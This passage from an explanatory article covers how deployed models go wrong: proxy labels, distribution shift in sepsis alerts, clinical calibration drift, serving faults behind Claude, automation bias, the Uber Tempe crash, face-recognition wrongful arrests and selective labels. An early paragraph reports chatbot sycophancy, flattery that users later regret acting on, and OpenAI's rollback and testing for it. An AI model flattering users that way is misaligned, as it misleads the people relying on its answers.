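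If no better label exists, developers can model the label's error. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, propose modeling it using what is known about how the label was produced, and testing how much the predictions depend on what is unknown. If the hospital knows only that group B's costs fall short of need by $1,000 to $3,000, the group B patient who cost $6,000 needs $7,000 to $9,000 of care. That patient should rank above a group A patient who needs $6,000, whatever the exact shortfall. Whether the same patient should rank above a group A patient who needs $8,000 depends on the exact shortfall, so the hospital would need better data or a doctor's assessment.

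Finding a better target for a chatbot is harder. After the rollback, OpenAI planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might help with people who enjoy flattery at first and later regret acting on it, but someone who has come to depend on a chatbot's agreement could remain satisfied for a long time. The company also promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good. These checks are probably more important, because they don't rely on the flattered user's approval.

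## Failures that begin after release

A model can have a sensible target and no harmful shortcut on the day of its release, yet go wrong later without anyone having altered it. The cause is often distribution shift, which researchers classify by the probability that changes. If $X$ stands for a model's inputs and $Y$ for the outcome it predicts, there are two ways to split the probability of seeing a particular input and outcome together, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out:

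$$P(X,Y)=P(Y\mid X)\,P(X)=P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

- In covariate shift, the mix of inputs $P(X)$ changes, but the chance of the outcome for any given input, $P(Y\mid X)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that developers train on daytime images and then use at night.
- In label shift, the frequency of the outcome $P(Y)$ changes, but cases with the outcome look the same as before, and so do cases without it. $P(X\mid Y)$ is constant.
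- In concept drift, the relation $P(Y\mid X)$ itself changes, so the same input now implies a different risk.

Suppose 200 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a fever. Of these, 40 develop sepsis, as do 10 of the other 800. A model that has learned these rates perfectly gives a risk of 20% to patients with a fever and 1.25% to the rest. Then one of three things changes. The hospital might cancel routine operations, so that half of its remaining patients have a fever. Sepsis might become twice as common. Or a virus might start to cause most of the fevers, so that only 5% of feverish patients have sepsis. The table gives figures per 1,000 patients for the unchanged model.

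| | Patients with fever | True risk with fever | True risk without | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 200 | 20% | 1.25% | 0.82 |
| Covariate shift | 500 | 20% | 1.25% | 0.75 |
| Label shift | 232 | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.82 |
| Concept drift | 200 | 5% | 1.25% | 0.65 |

After the covariate shift, every predicted risk is still correct, yet the AUROC falls. A real model would probably do worse, because it would have learned less about inputs that were rare in training. After the label shift, the AUROC stays the same, but the model now understates every patient's risk. Multiplying all the predicted odds by the same number would correct this. No such adjustment works for the concept drift, because the model overstates the risk fourfold for patients with a fever and is right about the others. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls concept drift perhaps the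 hardest of the three to adapt to, because $P(Y\mid X)$ is what a model estimates.

Real-world data rarely changes in only one way at a time. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that researchers have criticised the assumption of pure covariate or label shift as insufficient for common tasks.

### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of the pandemic

In 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital was using version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, which had ranked patients there poorly even before the pandemic. In April, between three and four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient arrived, nurses reported far too many alerts and the hospital switched them off. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the problem to changes in the patients that fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.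 COVID-19 also causes fever, so a fever had become weaker evidence of a bacterial infection. That would be concept drift, in addition to a change in the mix of patients.

Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious. This is plausible, but the published figures don't establish it. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, before and after each system's first COVID-19 case.

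| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many patients who were unlikely to set off an alert. If those patients had produced no alerts, their absence would have raised the share from 9% to 14%, but it could not have added 410 alerts a day. The extra alerts must have come from patients who scored higher than the hospitals' usual patients, either because they were in more danger or because the model overestimated the danger to patients with COVID-19. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so they could not tell which explanation was right. Karandeep Singh, who helped write both papers and chaired the committee that shut the model off, offered both explanations in the University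 of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

Neither paper reports harm to a patient, whether from the extra alerts or from the lack of alerts after the shutdown. The nurses noticed this fault because it made more work for them. If the virus had lowered patients' scores instead, there would have been fewer alerts, and probably nobody would have complained.

### Late, missing and wrongly processed data

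A model's inputs can also change without any change in the patients. Finlayson and colleagues mention routine updates to record software that change how the software defines a variable, so the number that reaches the model means something else.

An incident at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, shows how the same bad input can crash one program and make another produce wrong results without reporting an error. Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request to a website is to come from a bot. The model reads a list of features that the company refreshes every few minutes. Cloudflare (2025) explains that on 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled this list with duplicate entries. The list exceeded the limit on the number of features in Cloudflare's newer traffic software, which crashed. Visitors saw error pages, and an automated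 test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors. The older software reported no error but gave every request a score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would have seen large numbers of false positives, meaning that their sites turned away real people.

Medical models have similar faults. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of deaths in intensive care, reports several in its own software. In one case, the software filled in missing values differently after training than during it, which alone changed the AUROC on one outside group of patients by 0.13. None of the faults produced an error message, and the researchers found each one only by inspecting intermediate files.

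### Four clinical models over two years

Hospitals rarely follow a model for long enough to see whether such problems build up. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four models in routine use at one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months. During that time nobody retrained them or changed their inputs, alert thresholds or purpose. System A predicted which inpatients would need intensive care within 24 hours, and ward teams reviewed a list of patients whose predicted risk was above a threshold. System B predicted sepsis. System C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D used CT and MRI scans to predict a bad outcome within 30 days.

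Kopanitsa's main measure was the calibration slope. Let $p$ be the risk a model predicts and $q$ the share of such patients who go on to have the outcome. Analysts fit the line

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $b$ is the slope. A well-calibrated model has a slope of 1. If the slope is below 1, the model exaggerates the differences between patients. With a slope of 0.71, patients whose predicted odds are ten times higher than others' have real odds only about five times higher ($10^{0.71}\approx5.1$). Suppose such a model is still right about patients with a predicted risk of 9%, roughly the average for System A. Then only 28% of the patients it puts at 40% will need intensive care, and 3% of those it puts at 2%.

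The table gives each figure before release, in the first six months of use, and after that.

| | Calibration slope | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 |
| System B | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 |
| System C | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 |
| System D | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 |

In System A's first six months, the drop in AUROC was within the margin of error, but the drop in calibration slope was well outside it. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails earlier and more consistently than ranking. That conclusion fits Systems A and B well but fits System D badly, because System D's AUROC fell by 0.07, the most of the four, while its slope fell the least.

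It is also unclear whether System A's errors led to too many alarms or too few. The intercept $a$ fell from 0.02 to −0.36, but Kopanitsa doesn't specify which of two common methods the study used to calculate it. With one method, these values would mean that the model came to overstate the average patient's risk. With the other, they would mean, combined with the lower slope, that it understated the risk of most patients.

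To look for causes, Kopanitsa compared changes in the calibration slope with changes in the data and in the patients. In System A, a rise of one standard deviation in the share of missing inputs was associated with a slope 0.42 standard deviations lower. The figure was 0.35 for data delays and 0.05 for patient demographics, which could easily be chance for demographics. Missing inputs tracked the decline more closely than demographics did in all four systems. The association with delays in System C could also be chance. In Systems A and B, the inputs that increasingly went missing included recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. If a nurse enters a falling blood pressure an hour late, the model scores the patient on the older, normal reading.

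The study found only associations, so it does not establish this explanation, which is attractive partly because a hospital could act on it. An understaffed ward, for example, may record data late and also have sicker patients. Changes in the data tended to come before the decline in performance, which makes the explanation more likely but does not rule out a common cause such as understaffing. The comparison with demographics is also narrow, because patients' illnesses can change while their ages stay the same. Calibration did worsen somewhat for Systems A and B as the outcome's frequency shifted. Ward teams were also acting on System A's scores. If they kept some high-risk patients out of intensive care, the slope would fall even though the predictions had been right, an effect the study did not model.

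Other hospitals can't assume that their models will decline at the same rate. All four systems belonged to one organization, and Kopanitsa kept them anonymous, so outsiders can't check what changed around them. The study also left out any system that staff had retrained or adjusted, so it describes models that nobody maintained. It did not examine patient outcomes, so it can't be used to estimate how many patients the decline harmed, if any.

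Some evidence suggests that decline is common elsewhere. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites work by Vela and colleagues, who found that performance worsened over time in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations from several fields. The article notes that this does not mean 91% of medical tools will get worse. Direct evidence from live use is scarce. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for studies of clinical AI after the development stage. Only 18 studies qualified, and some of those did not involve live use.

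### Three faults in the servers that run Claude

The company that trained a chatbot's model usually also runs the computers that answer users' requests. A fault in those computers can make the answers worse even though the model hasn't changed. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three such faults in the service behind its Claude models.

| Fault | Began | Ended | Share of requests affected |
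|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 to 16 September, later on Amazon's platform | 0.8% for the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | 2 September | Not published |
| Likeliest word dropped | 25 or 26 August | 4 to 12 September | Not published |

The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how the system shared out work sent many more to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. A fault in a small share of requests can reach many users because each user sends many requests. Even at the original rate, someone sending 45 messages would have had a 30% chance of meeting the fault if the system had routed each message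 independently. But follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got bad answers repeatedly.

A wrong setting on one type of server caused the corrupted output. The setting occasionally led the model to give a high probability to text that should almost never appear, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an answer to an English question, or obvious syntax errors in code.

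The third fault affected how the language model chose tokens, the words or parts of words that it produces one at a time. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software chooses among the likeliest. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the software occasionally discarded the most probable token, because parts of the calculation ran at different levels of numerical precision and ranked different tokens highest. They added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate bug that sometimes made a fast, approximate method of finding the likeliest tokens give completely wrong results. The bug was hard to catch because it appeared or vanished depending on unrelated details, such as whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

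Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late August. Its evaluations had not picked up the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A fault that affects few requests is also hard to detect from a test score. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the model normally gets 80% right, and 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong server. Even if the model fails all eight of those, its score falls by less than one percentage point, while chance alone typically moves the score by 1.3 points. Anthropic was not running these evaluations continuously on the systems that served its users, so the routing fault may not have affected some of them at all. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Because the three faults overlapped and affected different models on different platforms,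 the complaints seemed to have no common cause.

### Claude Code in 2026

Something similar happened the following spring, this time because of changes to a product. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, the company reduced the amount of reasoning Claude Code did by default, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
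- On 26 March, it released a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later step, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Engineers fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. It removed the instruction four days later, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in performance.

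The first was a deliberate trade-off that many users disliked, and it hardly counts as a fault. The second was a silent failure. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the company's own daily use of the tool. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Anthropic did not say what share of sessions any of the three affected.

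Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Cybersecurity professionals warned that the code it wrote might have become dangerously poor. Their worry is reasonable because flawed code can stay in a program long after the company repairs the tool that wrote it, but neither Anthropic nor Fortune identified a resulting injury or security breach.

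In both episodes, users' complaints led Anthropic to faults that its own tests had missed. Complaints are an unreliable guide, though. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated a similar wave of complaints about Codex, its programming tool. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also found that a growing share of sessions were so long that the software had to replace earlier conversation with a summary, and tests confirmed that performance fell with each summary. Some of the decline users noticed may therefore have come from their longer sessions.

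## How people act on wrong outputs

A programmer whose coding tool gets worse can run the code and see it fail, but a radiologist or a detective rarely has such a quick test. Even so, many organisations have a person review a model's output before anyone acts on it, and treat this review as a safeguard.

Human review catches more errors when the reviewer judges independently of the model. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases, and a reviewer who hadn't seen its answers would get eight of those 10 right. If seeing the answers sways the reviewer so much that they get only two right, eight errors get through instead of two.

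### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or their own judgment. Researchers first described it in aviation. The clearest estimate of its effect in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, comes from an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, although no such product existed. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

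| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the first column. The suggestions after the first 10 were wrong 30% of the time, which is more than most hospitals would tolerate. Rarer errors would mislead radiologists less often, but would also give them less reason to stay alert.

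Deferring to a good tool is often sensible. Suppose an inexperienced radiologist working alone reads about 70% of mammograms correctly, with the same accuracy on the cases the tool gets wrong, and responds to suggestions as in the experiment. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, the radiologist's overall accuracy rises to about 77%, but accuracy on the 5% of cases the tool gets wrong falls from 70% to 20%. If the tool were wrong more than about 16% of the time, the radiologist would do better without it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes a similar pattern in pathology, where an AI assistant improved overall performance but led people to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases.

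Warning people doesn't seem to be enough. In chest X-ray experiments cited in the same review, clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. *Augmentation or erosion?* also raises the concern that a chatbot's fluent, confident language could make the bias stronger, though it found no studies that tested this directly.

False AI marks affected inexperienced readers most in one recent experiment. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, and some of the AI's marks pointed to harmless variations in an artery's shape. With these false marks, the number of readings in which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable fell from 19 of 30 to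 7 of 30. It fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

The experiment had too few readers to establish that experts are immune to wrong outputs, and very experienced radiologists were swayed by them in the mammogram experiment. The difference may be due to the task. A mark on a scan shows experts where to look, so they can recognise a normal artery there, whereas a rating alone for a whole mammogram gives them nothing specific to check.

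In the 2026 study *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a rating, some said the output had shown them something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. These are the residents' own explanations, but they suggest that AI can make doctors more confident in a diagnosis even when they have examined no new evidence.

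*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave residents deliberately wrong advice and counted every answer that matched it as automation bias. Some residents would have made the same mistake without the advice, so a count like this should be compared with answers given without AI. The aneurysm experiment included that comparison.

People taught to distrust the software may reject its advice even when it would have helped. Five radiology societies also warn of this problem, known as algorithmic aversion, in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024).

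### Too many alarms, or too few failures

Frequent false alarms can also cause alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding to alarms. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model was found to produce 21 to 35 alerts per true case. If each alert took five minutes to assess, finding one patient would take roughly two to three hours of work. At least 95% of these alerts were false, so a nurse who dismissed them all would usually be right, but would miss the patients the model had correctly flagged.

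Reducing false alarms doesn't remove the problem, because people also stop watching systems that rarely fail and are worse at noticing when they do. This effect is called automation complacency, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) discusses research on it in its report on a fatal crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Engineers had weakened the car's automatic response to avoid false alarms and were relying on a person to watch the road, but that person had stopped watching.

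### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The system, which used cameras, radar and lidar (laser distance measurement), detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and reported no fault in its sensors or software during the trip.

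| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
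| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; car plans to slow gradually |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but after each reclassification the software had only one position for her, so it could not calculate her direction of travel.

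The design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only for someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing this way, so it knew that they did. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

Once the software detected the danger, its braking rules left little chance of preventing the collision. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then held off braking for one second, without alerting the operator. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If braking within the limits still could not prevent a crash after the pause, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually,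 rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the pause made a fairly small difference. If the car had begun braking within its limits 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. If its braking had built up at the faster rate of 20 m/s³ that Uber later allowed, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. Predicting her path several seconds earlier would have helped much more. In Uber's simulation, updated software recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

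The Volvo had come with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its own braking system on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber solved both problems and left Volvo's system on.

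The remaining safeguard was the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the impact. She looked down again about six seconds before it and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin reacting. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

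About five months earlier, Uber had removed the second person from each test car. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the video. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber found 18 operators breaking its rule on phone use, so it had reason to expect others were doing the same.

The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with weak state oversight and Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, as Billeaud and Snow report in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*. Her inattention explains why nobody stopped the car that night, but replacing her with another lone operator would have left much of the risk in place, because the NTSB also concluded that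 humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Uber later put two people in each car again and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds.

### What a face search returns

Vasquez could have seen the danger by looking up, but a detective with a match from a face search may have only two similar photographs to judge it by.

Police use face searches to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with a database of photographs of known people. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, and its developers train it to give similar lists to photographs of the same person. The software compares the suspect's list with every list in the database and returns the closest faces. If police set it to return the 20 closest, it returns 20 whether or not the suspect is in the database. Police can instead set a minimum similarity score, which reduces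 false candidates but may not eliminate them.

Let $N$ be the number of photographs of other people and $f$ the chance that any one of them falsely matches. The expected number of false candidates is

$$N\times f.$$

If face recognition software searches 10 million photographs for a suspect and makes one false match per million comparisons, each search returns about 10 false candidates. If the suspect is in the database and the software finds the right photograph, about one candidate in 11 is correct. If the suspect is not in the database, every candidate is wrong. An error rate of one in a million would be excellent for unlocking a phone, which takes a single comparison. Even if the rate were a hundred times lower, about one in ten searches for someone absent from the database would still return an innocent person. Blurred or badly lit pictures raise the error rate.

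A facial recognition search returns the people, out of millions, who look most like the suspect, so even false candidates tend to resemble the suspect. An officer who compares the two photographs and finds them similar is therefore repeating the software's comparison without verifying the match. A witness will also tend to pick the software's candidate, even an innocent one, if police put that person in a photo lineup with people who look less like the suspect. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups of this kind.

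### Wrongful arrests

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after facial recognition wrongly identified him as a suspect. According to a 2021 report in The Verge, republished by techyes, police held him for 30 hours, although he had been driving home from work at the time of the incident. The ACLU alleged that police had used a "woefully substandard" image and had failed to mention the system's shortcomings. The department admitted to "sloppy investigative work", and the prosecutor's office apologised.

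Williams sued, and Detroit settled in 2024. Humanoid Liability, a website on AI injury claims, puts the payment at $300,000. Police had not found evidence independent of the facial recognition search. Under the settlement, Detroit officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup. OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that the department's searches have fallen by 91% since 2023. Fewer searches mean fewer opportunities for error, but the decline does not show whether each remaining search is safer.

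A weak lead can also look stronger as it passes from one person to another. Yu and Wessler describe the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who had never been to Maryland. After someone fraudulently withdrew money from banks in three Maryland counties, a bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in the first county that facial recognition software had identified her. Police in the other two learned only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's investigation, so they could mistake one search result for two pieces of evidence.

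Detectives thought the photographs looked alike and did not check whether she could have been in Maryland. She spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the last charges. The ACLU represents her, so this is her side's account.

In other cases police overlooked obvious physical differences between the suspect and the person they arrested. Michael Oliver had tattoos covering both arms, Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the suspect. Police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for the results of DNA and fingerprint tests that would have pointed to someone else. These checks would have been a small burden compared with the harm a wrongful arrest can do. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that Angela Lipps, whom US Marshals arrested at gunpoint while she was babysitting,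 is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million.

Many police departments tell officers to treat a face recognition match only as a lead. In a Kentucky lawsuit, Alain Vizcay Osorio alleges that a detective in Florence ignored such a policy and arrested him for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit and ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether the detective did what Osorio alleges.

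Looking for more evidence does not correct a wrong face recognition match if police disregard what they find. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) describes the arrest of Robert Dillon, who was accused of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. His suit alleges that a restaurant employee had called the suspect a "regular", that a search of licence plate records did not find Dillon's car nearby, and that police did not tell the court about either. The case against him rested on the face search and a witness who picked his photograph from a lineup.

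The ACLU had counted 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States by June 2026. That count does not seem to include Osorio's arrest, because the ACLU's list of states leaves out Kentucky, so the known total is probably at least 16. FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented cases as of March 2026.

None of these counts gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many arrests have followed a face search. They also don't show how fast the problem is growing. The ACLU knew of at least seven cases in 2024, but some of those it has added since, including Kimberlee Williams's, date from 2021. Wrongful arrests come to light most easily when the person has a strong alibi and a lawyer, and an innocent person who accepted a plea deal might never appear in a count, so the true number is probably higher.

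Most of the people in the known cases of wrongful arrest based on false facial recognition matches are Black, and tests have found higher false match rates for people of colour, women, and younger and older people. The differences are now very small for the top-ranked algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Better software should produce fewer false candidates, but police would still have to check the ones that remain.

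### Rite Aid

A shop that runs face searches continuously might compare 500 customers a day with 20,000 stored images. That makes 10 million comparisons, so one false match per million would produce about 10 false alerts a day. If one person from the database walks in each week, staff would get about 70 false alerts for every true one.

In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition recklessly in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid built a database of tens of thousands of images of people it suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. When a customer's face on camera seemed to match one in the database, software sent an alert to employees' phones.

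The FTC says Rite Aid's facial recognition system produced thousands of false matches. Employees acted on them by following customers, searching them, ordering them to leave, calling the police, or accusing them of theft in front of friends and family. Sumability's *Rite Aid Banned from Facial Recognition Use* mentions an 11-year-old girl whom staff searched after a false match. False alerts were more likely in stores in areas where the largest group was Black or Asian than where it was white.

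Rite Aid allegedly never tested the software's accuracy before using it and did not ask either of its two suppliers for test results. According to the FTC's guidance for businesses, one supplier warned that poor-quality images were useless, but the company regularly used blurred pictures taken in poor light. Staff training focused on operating the website and adding new images, so the employees who had to judge the alerts were poorly prepared to recognise false ones.

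Rite Aid also had no procedure for tracking how many alerts were false or what employees did about them. A later version of the system let employees report a "bad match", and Rite Aid required them to use it, but allegedly never made sure that they did. Even without those reports, Rite Aid could have found false alerts by counting the alerts for each image, without knowing who any of the customers were. Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition* describes one image that set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores within five days. Nobody could have visited that many stores in that time, so most of those alerts must have been false.

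Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The company told Fierce Healthcare that it fundamentally disagreed with them (*Rite Aid's 'reckless' use of AI facial recognition tech earns 5-year ban*). It said the system was a pilot in a limited number of stores and that it had ended the pilot more than three years earlier. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* reached the federal court in February 2024. The settlement bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and requires it to delete the images and any algorithms built from them.

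According to Axios' *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban* (2023), the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had told employees not to reveal its facial recognition system to customers. Someone whom staff wrongly accused of shoplifting could complain about the employee, but would have had no reason to suspect the software. If Rite Aid ever uses a similar biometric system again, it must tell customers when it takes action against them because of an alert, and must investigate their complaints.

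## When a model's own decisions hide its errors

Rite Aid could have found many of its false alerts in data it already had, but other organisations can't do this when acting on a model's output prevents the event that would have shown whether the output was right. If a bank turns down an applicant who would have repaid a loan, it never learns of its mistake. If a welfare office never investigates a claimant, it never finds out whether the claim was honest. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because organisations learn the true outcome only for the people they chose to approve, release or examine.

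### Outcomes that nobody can record

A bank can count the borrowers it approved who then defaulted, but not the applicants it rejected who would have repaid. A model that is far too strict can therefore look excellent in the bank's records. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out that employers likewise observe job performance only for the candidates they hire.

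Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default. If it had approved everyone, the default rate could have been anything from 3% (if none of the rejected applicants defaulted) to 43% (if all of them did). The bank can't use its records to narrow that range without assuming something about the 400 applicants it rejected.

The people making the decisions may also know things that the database doesn't contain. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail. Courts want to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime, but they can observe this only for defendants they release. Suppose two defendants have identical records, but one makes threats in the courtroom. The judge detains him and releases the other, who causes no trouble. A model trained on released defendants will learn that people with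 this record are safe and will give both men a low risk score.

Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it contains too few of. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires two conditions to recover a model's exact performance from selective labels. First, the recorded information has to account for any link between the decision and the outcome, which it doesn't in the courtroom example. Second, every kind of person must have had a real chance of selection. If all loan officers reject applicants under 20, the data contain no borrowers of that age to weight more heavily. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that the standard corrections often fail even when the data contain everything the experts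 knew. They propose using cases on which experts consistently agree. This is sensible where the experts are right, but any prejudice they all share would enter the training data as fact.

Disagreement between decision-makers can help reveal outcomes that one decision-maker's choices hide. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one judge might release a defendant whom another would detain. Suppose a court assigns cases at random. A strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants, and 6 of them miss their hearing. A lenient judge releases 80, and 12 miss theirs. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, the 20 extra defendants account for 6 extra missed hearings, a rate of 30%. The court can therefore estimate the risk for some of the people the strict judge detains, but not for the 20 in every 100 whom both judges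 detain.

### Checks that decide where the next checks go

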